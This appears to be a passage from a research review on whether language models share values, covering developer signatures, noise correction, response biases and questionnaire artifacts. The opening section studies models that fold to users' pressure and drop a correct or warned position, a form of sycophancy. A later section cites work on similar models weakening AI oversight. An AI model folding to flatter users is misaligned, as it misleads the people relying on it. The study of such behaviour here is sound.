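The study covered 60 models from 13 developers, with two runs of each scene. Parikh read 40 of the conversations and developed 17 codes for a model's manner, such as naming the user's feelings or warning of consequences. Six language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI applied the codes to every conversation, and a code counted if at least three of them marked it. Parikh used three scenes to develop the codes and later wrote the other six for a replication with a slightly different set of models. He set the replication's predictions and standard for success in advance.

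How often a model folded depended mainly on its generation. On the first three scenes, the share of conversations in which a model folded had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure of general ability, and −0.67 with release date. On the six new scenes, the correlation with capability was −0.69. The trend also appeared within companies, with a correlation of −0.58 on the first scenes. Because newer models are so consistently more capable, Parikh could not tell whether capability or release date mattered. The developer accounted for 27% of the variation between models in how often they folded, which was not clearly more than the average of about 16% when developer labels are shuffled at random.

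Six of the 17 codes for manner, however, varied by developer on the first scenes far more than chance would explain, even after a correction for testing so many codes. The table gives the share of variation between models that lies between developers.

| Manner | First three scenes | Six new scenes | Correlation with capability (first scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held and named the user's feelings | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
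| Folded but warned | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.55 |
| Folded and wrote the requested document | 0.56 | 0.25 (not significant) | −0.27 |
| Held and warned | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Held and cited its own rules or nature | 0.52 | 0.24 (not significant) | −0.18 |
| Held and offered an alternative | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Parikh found that all six differences between developers remained nearly as large after allowing for release date. They would have mostly disappeared if they had arisen only because newer models behaved better and some companies had newer models. The clearest case is warning while holding, which had almost no relation to capability, although more than half of its variation was between developers. The same conversations therefore showed both a trend common to most companies and differences between developers that the trend could not explain.

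Anthropic's models named the user's feelings in 77% of the first conversations, against an average of 41% across all models, and in 78% of the new ones, against 49%. OpenAI's models were distinctive for warning less often. They did so in 16% of the first conversations, against an average of 38%, and in 28% of the new ones, against 43%.

Two of the six signatures failed to replicate: writing the requested document, which had been typical of Meta's models, and citing rules or the model's status as an AI, which had been typical of Google's. Both occur mainly when a user asks for something the model should refuse, and only three of the new scenes included such a request. Within those three, citing rules or AI status varied by developer (p = 0.043), while writing the document fell just short of significance (p = 0.077). Neither varied by developer in two or more individual scenes, which was Parikh's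 test for a signature that extends beyond one situation. Folding with a warning also failed that test, although it replicated when Parikh pooled the scenes.

The result for offering an alternative has another weakness, because models that hold more often have more chances to hold in any particular manner. When Parikh counted only conversations in which the model held, the developer's share for offering an alternative on the new scenes fell to 0.08, well within chance. Naming feelings and warning while holding survived this check, at 0.35 and 0.45, and are the strongest evidence of a developer's influence. The replication succeeded by the standard set in advance, with four of the six codes and three of the four company profiles passing, though Google's profile passed on a single code.

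The new scenes also complicate the claim that folding depends only on generation. Anthropic's models folded in 7% of these conversations, OpenAI's in 38% and Meta's in 58%, and the developer effect was now significant. Much of this effect came from one scene, in which a student is leaving nursing school in the last semester to run an Etsy shop and asks the model to be happy for them. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded in both runs. The newest of them typically gave two careful warnings and then apologised for focusing on the risks. Parikh counts this as folding but accepts that a reasonable person might respond the same way.

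That scene may be better evidence about values than the multiplication one, because people can disagree about when to stop warning and offer support. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards had held their position in every conversation, which looks like a different company policy. But Claude Opus 5.5, released the day Parikh ran the new scenes, gave in during both runs of the nursing scene.

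Agreement among the human coders was modest (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the labels need checking. Parikh removed each company's coding models in turn, and all six original developer effects remained. A simple search for empathetic phrases also correlated at 0.71 with the coded rate of naming feelings. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the coding. It is harder to say whether a habit of naming feelings amounts to a value.

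### Shared ancestry, defaults and style

Models from one developer share post-training, but they may also have much of the same pre-training data, the same default instructions and a similar writing style. Any of these could make them look alike.

Default instructions are the easiest explanation to rule out, because Parikh replaced every company's default with the same short system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and the developer differences remained. Writing style is harder to rule out in studies of free text. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that model families have distinct moral vocabularies, which depend more on alignment training than on size. Style has much less influence when a model only picks a number or an option, as in the studies by Kirgis, Rahman and Salam, and Bosnjakovic. Those studies also found family resemblances, though less consistently.

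The most serious objection is that models may resemble each other because they share a base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, three times per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. They then compared groupings using the silhouette score, which is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained showed the same pattern.

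This suggests that the base model can matter more than the tuning. But the groups were loose, the models were small, and cognitive biases are errors of reasoning rather than values. When Bhatia and colleagues measured stances on moral and political topics, changing the example answers gave the same base model a different profile. Both results could be right if pre-training affects how a model reasons more than tuning does, and tuning affects the positions it takes more than pre-training does. No study here compares the same base model after full post-training by two companies, which would be the most direct test. For now, the evidence that each developer's models have distinctive values is stronger than the evidence that post-training causes them.

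A profile of a developer's models measured on one generation may also be badly wrong for the next. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 economic games. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or generation did. But cooperation rates also changed between generations from the same developer. OpenAI's "mini" models cooperated 50.3% of the time in the GPT-4o generation and 6.3% in the GPT-5 generation, while Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3.

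Affonso also compared the wording of the models' reasoning during the games. Models from different companies were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same company. Without Anthropic's models the ratio fell to 1.0, so the other companies' models were no closer to models from their own company than to models from different ones. Anthropic's models were also the most alike in Bosnjakovic's study, although the two Claude models in CCD-Bench were further apart than the Llama or Gemini pairs. The case for a lasting company profile is therefore much stronger for Anthropic than for developers in general.

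## The case that capability explains the similarity

Both views so far treat similar profiles as a sign of similar values, but sceptics have a simpler explanation, which is capability. Capable models give much the same answer when a question is repeated, and they understand what it means. Either ability can make two profiles look more alike even if the models' preferences stay the same. If that is what happens, Mazeika and colleagues' finding that utilities grow more alike as MMLU scores rise is weak evidence about values.

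### Steadier answers

The argument about steadiness rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose that each measured profile is a true profile plus random error, where the true profile is what the model's answers would average out to over endless repetition. If the errors in two profiles are unrelated to each other and to the true profiles, they do not change the covariance, which measures how far the two profiles rise and fall together. But they do add to the variance of each profile. With a reliability of 0.5, for example, the measured variance is twice the true variance. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so

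observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". The table applies the formula to three pairs of hypothetical models. Every pair has a true correlation of 0.8, and only the reliabilities differ.

| Pair | Reliabilities | True correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
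| One weak, one strong | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Two strong models | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

In a grid of these numbers ordered by ability, similarity would rise from low among the weak models to high among the strong ones. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the same general pattern in their grid as convergence, although here the models' underlying agreement is the same throughout.

More sampling would produce the same rise in correlation. If one round of questions has reliability ρ, the average of K rounds has reliability Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), so averaging 20 rounds raises a reliability of 0.3 to 0.90. Doing this for both weak models would raise the correlation between them from 0.24 to 0.72 without changing either model.

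The amount of noise in the 2025 data is less clear. Consistency rose with MMLU scores, as the argument requires, but each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons, and the models answered each comparison repeatedly. This much sampling may have mostly averaged out the random variation between samples, even for weak models.

But repeating a prompt does not remove the effect of its exact wording on a model's answers. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend using different wordings and option orders as the repetitions when they are interchangeable ways of asking the same thing. They used 16 such combinations to measure how hard benchmark questions were for several models. For every model, the difficulty scores from any single combination had a reliability of at most 0.65. A weak model could give the same answer 20 times to one description of an event and a different answer to a paraphrase.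 Its utilities would then look reliable even though they partly reflected the phrasing.

### Correcting for noise

The formula also works in reverse. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation, so 0.24 divided by 0.3 gives back 0.8. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this correction in 1904.

The correction is least trustworthy for models with the least reliable scores, which are also the models that need it most. Suppose two very weak models have an observed correlation of 0.05 and estimated reliabilities of 0.04 and 0.02. The corrected correlation would be about 1.8, which is impossible. Li and Ni found this problem in real data when they compared two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network to learn. In 70 of 100 image categories, Spearman's correction gave a correlation above 1 or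 below −1. They also proved that the correction's expected squared error is infinite, even when researchers estimate the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs.

Their remedy is to correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction deliberately cautious. In simulations with 500 items, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 without correction to 0.048. The rule gives no corrected value for some pairs. If this happened with the weakest models in a convergence study, their low similarity would be compatible with shared values, opposed values or no values, and evidence for the trend would have to come from the other models.

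### Errors that models share

Spearman's correction assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. If the errors are related, noise can raise an observed correlation instead of lowering it. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gives an exact formula for this. He applied it to models' predictions of the next token, but the algebra holds for any two profiles. It writes each profile as a common reference plus that model's own deviation:

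correlation = (S + c₁ + c₂ + k) / √((S + v₁ + 2c₁)(S + v₂ + 2c₂))

S is the variance of the reference profile, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two deviations. The terms c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of each deviation with the reference, and k is the covariance between the two deviations.

Suppose S, v₁ and v₂ are all 1, and c₁ and c₂ are 0. If the deviations are unrelated, k is 0 and the correlation is 0.5. If k is 0.6, the correlation is 0.8, although each model is as far from the reference as before. In Picozzi's tests, all 60 measured values of k were zero or higher, so models tended to depart from the reference in the same direction, as one would expect of models trained on much the same text.

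In a value study, a shared error might be a misreading. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes describe changes from an unstated starting point. If strong models all assume the same starting point while weak ones assume nothing in particular, the strong models' utilities will agree for a reason unrelated to what they favour.

The formula does not separate errors from values, though. If the reference is the average answer in a human survey, k covers everything that two models have in common beyond that average, including shared misreadings and any real preference that the models share and people do not. Telling these apart requires further evidence, such as whether the shared deviation persists when the question is paraphrased.

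### Easy questions and contested ones

Capability can also raise similarity by helping models with easy questions. Suppose two models assign utilities to a cure for a disease, a new war, a tax cut and a rise in public spending. The first model's profile is (3, −3, 1, −1) and the second's is (3, −3, −1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 9 + 9 − 1 − 1 = 16. Both profiles have a squared length of 20, so their cosine similarity is 16/20, or 0.8. This high similarity comes entirely from agreement about the cure and the war. The cosine is −1 on the tax cut and the spending alone, which are the only two outcomes that divide people.

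Two weaker models might have the same political disagreement but often misread the easy questions, giving them profiles of (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) and a cosine of 0. As the models learn to recognise that a cure is good and a war is bad, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.8, while their disagreement about taxes and spending does not change. Unlike attenuation, which depends on noise, this effect would occur even if the models' answers were perfectly repeatable.

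The 500 outcomes in the 2025 study include both easy and contested questions. Few people, for example, would prefer a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. An analyst could check how much the easy outcomes affect the similarities by recalculating them on contested outcomes alone. It would be fairer to choose the contested outcomes in advance, using answers from people or from models outside the comparison, because picking outcomes on which the compared models disagree would guarantee a low score.

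Mazeika and colleagues' policy proposals divided the simulated politicians, but most models still took similar positions on them. This counts against this part of the sceptics' case, because it shows that the models' agreement extends beyond questions with obvious answers. It doesn't show that models agree more as they become more capable. Testing that would require comparing the weak and strong models on the contested questions alone.

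### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers who compare models on exam questions have a standard way to account for easy questions, which is to calculate how often the models would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, even if they have nothing else in common. With independent errors, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their right-or-wrong results would match on 82%. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%.

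Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two strong models match on 91% of questions, their corrected agreement is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. If the two weaker models match on 75%, theirs is 0.25/0.50, also 0.5. The strong pair looks more alike in the raw figures, but both pairs are halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

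The team refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to every option. They calculated expected agreement by assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would.

Goel and colleagues found that, even after this correction, leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When nine models judged whether other models' answers were correct, they also gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by this corrected measure. The partial correlation between similarity and score, which removes the effect of the answering model's accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

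This finding supports the sceptics because it shows that models become more alike as they become more capable, even on exam questions, where values have little to do with the answer. But it also limits their argument, because correcting for accuracy would have removed the trend if strong models were alike only in getting more questions right. Strong models also share particular mistakes, which suggests a common influence such as overlapping training data. Mazeika and colleagues give much the same explanation for convergence in values.

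The correction cannot be applied directly to value questions because they have no correct answers, so there is no accuracy from which to calculate expected agreement. A common substitute is Cohen's kappa, which calculates expected agreement from how often each model uses each answer. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) used it to compare models that labelled songs for psychological themes. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.82 for self-esteem but only 0.34 for seeking belonging, although their raw agreement on that theme was still fairly high. This can happen when a theme is rare. If two models each independently applied a label to 5% of songs, they would agree on 90.5% of songs by chance.

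However, kappa adds little to raw agreement when models must choose between two outcomes. If researchers present every pair of outcomes in both orders, a model with steady preferences chooses "A" about half the time, whatever those preferences are. Expected agreement is then about 50% for any two models, and an easy choice, such as between falling poverty and a kayak, counts as much as a contested one.

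Another possible baseline is how often two people picked at random agree. If 95% of people prefer one of two options, they will agree 90.5% of the time. If 60% prefer it, they will agree 52% of the time. Only agreement above that rate would then count as similarity between models. But this assumes an answer to the question under dispute. Someone who thinks that models are converging on ordinary human values would object that the baseline removes the agreement those values produce.

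### Oaks, hammers and rivers

If models also converge on choices unrelated to values, a general cause of their similarity becomes more plausible. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one word in each of 95 categories, such as trees, tools and cheeses, and also asked them to "pick a word". Each model received every prompt eight times. An earlier round covered 44 models and 31 prompts.

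The models gave very similar answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees they named, compared with 31% for people, and "hammer" made up 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Across 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. The census shows strong agreement among models, but it gives no reason to think that they value oaks.

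Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were given the answers of all the others. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means that the answers were half as likely. The scores partly support the argument about steadiness. Models whose answers varied more from run to run also scored as more unusual, with a correlation of 0.85. When Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer, some models that had seemed unusual scored closer to the rest. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, fell from 3.04 bits to 1.95. But the ranking of the models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions, so random variation exaggerated the differences between models but did not create most of them.

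The census gives weaker support to the idea that models conform more as they improve. Among six major developers, newer models gave more conventional answers overall, but the trend was no longer significant once Parikh compared small models with small models and flagships with flagships. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models followed the trend. Claude models followed it up to Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model of all at 1.00 bits, but several of the next generation reversed it, including Claude Opus 5 (1.67), Claude Fable 5 (1.76) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1.98). The reversal was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5 (1.35) and Claude Fable 5.1 (1.30).

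Post-training appears to have a large effect. DeepSeek built its V3-0324 and V3.2 models on the same base, but V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and the later V3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest score. Much of the gap came from V3.2 varying its answers more.

One comparison also suggests that models can agree on values without agreeing on words. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers in the census, at 5.30 bits, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was fairly conventional at 1.43. In Rahman and Salam's cultural dilemmas, the two models had almost indistinguishable profiles. Those profiles were coarse, with only ten numbers each, but a single tendency to conform would not easily produce both results.

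### Agreement before post-training

Some of this uniformity seems to come from pre-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) studied it with metaphors about five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. These metaphors taught the format "X is a Y" but contained none of the five topics or the images that models usually attach to them. For every topic except hope, the tuned model still favoured one image, such as a river for time.

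The team then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1% to 12%. The model began to use implausible images, such as time as a sandwich, only after the team had repeated them five to seven times. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens existing preferences. The repetition result means that fine-tuning can also create new ones, given enough examples.

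The study found similar preferences in untuned base models. After an opening such as "Sure! Happy to help", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while base models from the OLMo and Qwen families compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. The study covered five topics and fine-tuned only one base model, so its findings may not extend to moral questions.

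Parikh also found shared preferences in base models. Among the most popular census answers in each category, the models gave the overall favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. But the largest OLMo base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, and the word became its top answer after fine-tuning. At least some shared habits therefore seem to come from post-training.

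Picozzi connects agreement between base models more directly to ability. For each model, he measured how differently it would continue each of 200 texts, then compared these patterns between models. The Pythia models come in several sizes and learned from the same text. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the 6.9-billion-parameter version, while the 1.4-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.93 with it.

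He also proved that two models must become more alike as they predict the same language more accurately, because the average squared difference between their patterns is at most four times the sum of their prediction errors (measured as the excess over the best possible prediction). In a further experiment with artificial languages, changing the language changed the pattern, but changing the network's design hardly affected it.

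These results make some convergence among capable models unsurprising, whether or not the questions concern values. But they also fit the pre-training explanation that Mazeika and colleagues prefer, in which models acquire similar value judgments by becoming more capable.

### When weak models look alike

A weak model sometimes closely resembles a much stronger one, even though attenuation should make weak models look different from all others. Mohammadi and colleagues drew one tree from each of two international surveys of moral attitudes. In the tree based on the Pew Research Center's survey, the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, merged early with Google's Gemma model with nine billion. Yet GPT-2's scores correlated with the human answers at 0.163, and Gemma's at 0.573.

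These figures are compatible, but they limit how similar the two models can be. If two profiles correlate with a third at 0.163 and 0.573, their correlation with each other cannot exceed about 0.90. Within that limit, the models can share much that has little to do with human moral judgments.

Their common pattern may come from the wording. A model can assign a higher probability to "never justifiable" than to "always justifiable" because of how often each phrase follows similar words in ordinary text, without representing what people in that country believe. Two models trained on similar English text might share that tendency even if only one has also learned something about the country. This would correspond to a large k in Picozzi's formula.

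Sampling noise cannot explain the pairing, because the method uses probabilities directly and gives the same result every time. But the pairing did not recur in the tree for the World Values Survey, where the small GPT-2 paired with GPT-2 Large. The Pew questions covered only eight topics, so a few chance matches between topics could have had a large effect.

That second tree also fits poorly with convergence. Several large or instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, joined the others only near the top, where the least similar groups merge. The OpenAI models gave direct ratings while the others supplied probabilities, and that difference in method may explain part of the distance. Either way, closeness in such a tree is weak evidence of shared values until researchers show that the profiles measure moral judgment in both models.

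### Is steadiness part of having values?

Defenders of the shared-values view can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. A person who chose freedom over security in the morning and security over freedom in the afternoon, for no reason, would have no settled preference for measurement error to hide. On this view, weak models likewise have no values hidden by noise, and developing values means coming to answer consistently. Having values would also require reading questions correctly, since a model that cannot tell a cure from a disease cannot value either.

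The idea of a "true profile" is questionable for a model that chooses almost at random, because that profile is only the slight average tilt of its choices. A corrected correlation of 0.8 between two such models means that these tilts match, but it would be odd to say that the models share values in the way that two consistent models do. The rise in similarity with capability is also real for people who use the models, because strong models act alike far more often than weak ones do.

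But becoming steadier is different from becoming more similar. If the tilts of weak models already matched, greater capability has made a shared tilt firmer without changing its direction. If the tilts were unrelated and strong models now agree, the content of their preferences has converged. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart using the uncorrected grid. Only in the first case could they learn the direction of a future model's preferences from today's weak models.

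Steadiness is also not enough to make an answer a value. Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs when Parikh asked for a cheese. Answers can also be steady in one format but shift in another. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models for the most they would pay in tax for various public benefits. Letting the models reason first multiplied the amounts by 2.8 for Claude Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o. A defender who counts steadiness as part of having values should therefore look for it across question formats as well as repeated runs.

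### A test with the 2025 data

Reanalyzing the individual choices behind the 2025 utilities could settle much of this dispute. An analyst would split each model's answers into two random halves, fit utilities to each half, and correlate the two sets to estimate reliability. The analyst would then compare models using the cautious correction that Li and Ni recommend, leaving out any model whose reliability was not clearly above zero, and check whether the corrected similarities still rose with MMLU score, first for all 500 outcomes and then for a set of contested ones chosen in advance.

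The two accounts predict different results. Suppose the observed correlation between two weak models is 0.24. If each model's reliability is 0.3, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.8, about what strong models would show, and the apparent convergence is mostly noise. If each model's reliability is 0.9, the corrected correlation is only 0.27, and the strong models really are more alike. If the correlation rose with capability across all outcomes but not on the contested ones, that would suggest easy questions caused the rise. Unlike subtracting a capability index, this approach would not remove real changes in preferences caused by greater capability.

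Splitting the existing answers into halves would still count reactions to particular wordings as reliable preferences, because both halves would use the same descriptions of the outcomes. Distinguishing those reactions from preferences would require new answers to paraphrased descriptions, from both weak and strong models.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this reanalysis. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* provides newer data of a similar kind, with downloadable choices between pairs of people, companies and countries. It cannot replace the 2025 data, because each model answered each question only once in each order, which leaves little basis for estimating random variation. It also covers at most six models, all leading ones in 2026, so it has no weak models for testing a trend.

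## The case that response habits explain the differences

Correcting for noise removes only errors that change from one measurement to the next. If a model consistently tends to pick high numbers on every rating scale, the habit will look like a stable trait in a reliability check. Some researchers therefore argue that most measured differences between models come from response styles. If they are right, clustering models by their questionnaire answers partly sorts them by how they use the scale. The argument is mainly about why models differ, so it is compatible with the view that capability makes them alike.

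### Separating a trait from a habit

The most detailed evidence comes from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026). Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, on 29 instruments. Five came from a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Large groups of people had already completed both sets.

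Personality questionnaires often include both forward items, where agreement indicates more of a trait, and reverse items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to agree with everything, which psychologists call acquiescence, agrees with both.

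Meyer and colleagues express each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the response bias and ε is random error. The sign k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, so the trait pushes the two kinds of answer apart while the bias pushes both the same way. Averaging over many items makes the random error small, which leaves

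forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Half the difference between these means is the trait's distance from the midpoint. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, is the bias.

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse items of a five-point neuroticism scale, whose midpoint is 3. Its trait deviation is (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 0.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is close to the midpoint on neuroticism but tends strongly to choose high numbers. A researcher who used only the forward items would score it 4.0 and conclude that it was anxious, while one who used only the reverse items would flip 3.6 to 2.4 and conclude that it was calm.

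### How much of the variation is bias

The same method shows how the members of a group differ. The correlation between their forward and reverse means, ρ, is negative if they differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Under the equation above, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation.

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Random error cannot explain this difference, because it pulls both shares towards 50%. When the five models that gave the same number for every item are excluded, the correlations are between 0.55 and 0.74, which still imply bias shares of about 78–87%.

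Bias declined only weakly with size. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the amount of bias and the logarithm of size ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The finding is therefore weaker for leading models, although ten models are too few to say much about how they differ from one another.

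An instrument can have high reliability and still have this problem. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well items agree, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. Across all 29 instruments, that average correlated at −0.95 with the share of reverse items for the models, compared with −0.41 for people.

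The bias also ran in both directions, with some models leaning towards high answers and others towards low ones, so a trained eagerness to agree is an unlikely explanation. This is consistent with other work on yes-or-no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the model. A habit whose direction varies between models could easily split a sample into groups that seem to differ in values.

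A high bias share could mean either that the bias is large or that models hardly differ in personality. The second explanation would fit the view that models have converged on a shared assistant personality. But that personality would presumably be agreeable and conscientious, and the models' estimated traits lay near the midpoint on all five dimensions. It seems more likely that the questionnaire measured little about the models except how they used the scale.

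### From personality to values

Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk attitudes, and they say other domains remain to be tested. Extending their result to values is therefore an inference, and how well it holds depends on how researchers collect and combine the models' answers.

To score a scale, a researcher flips the answers to the reverse items and averages them with the answers to the forward ones. Under their equation, if a share p of the items are reverse, the score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the bias b affects the score unless exactly half the items are reverse. The table shows how much a bias of 0.8 adds to the score at different values of p.

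| Share of reverse items | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.8 |
| One quarter | +0.4 |
| One half | 0 |
| Three quarters | −0.4 |

If a battery contains all four kinds of scale, every model that tends to choose high numbers gets the same pattern of peaks and dips. Two such models could have correlated profiles without sharing any trait. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so using correlation removes the bias only when all the scales have the same mixture. Studies that join several questionnaires into one profile, as Shao and colleagues did, could have this problem.

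Response habits affect other designs less. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a preference for answering "A" cancels out. Kirgis had models rate how wrong various acts were and found that the same model could be harsh about cruelty and lenient about disloyalty. A habit of giving high numbers could not produce that pattern, because it would make a model look harsh about everything.

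The amount of bias also varies by instrument. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that every model distinguished forward-worded from reverse-worded survey questions less sharply than people did. The median general-purpose model's tendency to agree differed from people's by only 0.21 standard deviations, but among specialised "decision models" the difference reached 3.54.

Models can also differ in ways that their overall lean does not explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 kinds of scale, such as how positive, masculine or morally relevant each word was. They divided the variation in ratings into agreement between models, each model's overall lean, differences specific to a model and a word, and random error. The differences specific to a model and a word made up 16.9% of the variation on average, whereas chance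 would have produced less than 0.04%. A model's differences on one scale were also easier to predict from its own differences on the other scales than from those of other models.

Response style could still explain part of this. Subtracting each model's average does not remove a habit of using the ends of the scale, which raises ratings for some words and lowers them for others. The morality scale also showed substantial bias, and models used it to rate only how strongly a word relates to morality, not what is right. Even so, the study makes it unlikely that models differ only in how they use numbers.

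### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including ones on Schwartz's values and on moral foundations. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score, based on the main way the models' answers to it differed, then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 or below −0.5.

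The 47.1% figure describes the summary scores, not all the answers. A habit that affects every questionnaire will often dominate each summary, while finer differences are lost. The component's share of the full data could therefore be much smaller.

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the first component partly as a difference in how readily models attribute experiences to themselves. To test this, they asked the models to answer again as a typical human would. Disagreement between models fell, with the typical variance of an item dropping by about 61%. The team then scored each model's original answers, giving more weight to items on which disagreement had fallen more. These scores correlated at 0.864 with the first component.

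Two of the 20 items with the largest falls in variance came from the questionnaire on Schwartz's values: "I seek out pleasure in life" and "I value my creativity and individuality". On the pleasure item, the variance was about 16 times as large without the instruction to simulate a human. A low score may therefore mean that a model avoids describing itself as having pleasures, rather than that it ranks pleasure low when advising a person.

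Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, also played a part. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated items on six properties. In a joint analysis of 289 items, those about inner life tended to rise with the component (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), and those that would make a person look good tended to fall (−0.41). Models that scored higher on the component thus tended to claim experiences more readily and to give fewer answers that would make a person look good. The six properties explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the component.

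A model's developer does not determine its position, since models from the same developer were sometimes far apart. The scores ran from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54.

The content of the items suggests that a first component need not reflect general capability, so an analysis that removes one on that assumption may be removing something else. Capability is still a possible explanation, though, because in both the OpenAI and Google pairs the stronger version scored lower. Plisiecki and colleagues related the component to the meaning of the items, not to benchmark results. An easy next step would be to correlate their published scores with a capability index.

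### Answers that make a good impression

Reverse items do not detect social desirability. A model that has learned to give answers that make it appear agreeable agrees with "I sympathise with others" and disagrees with "I insult people". Its mean score rises on forward items and falls on reverse items, as it would for a genuinely agreeable respondent, so this pattern counts as a trait in Meyer and colleagues' decomposition.

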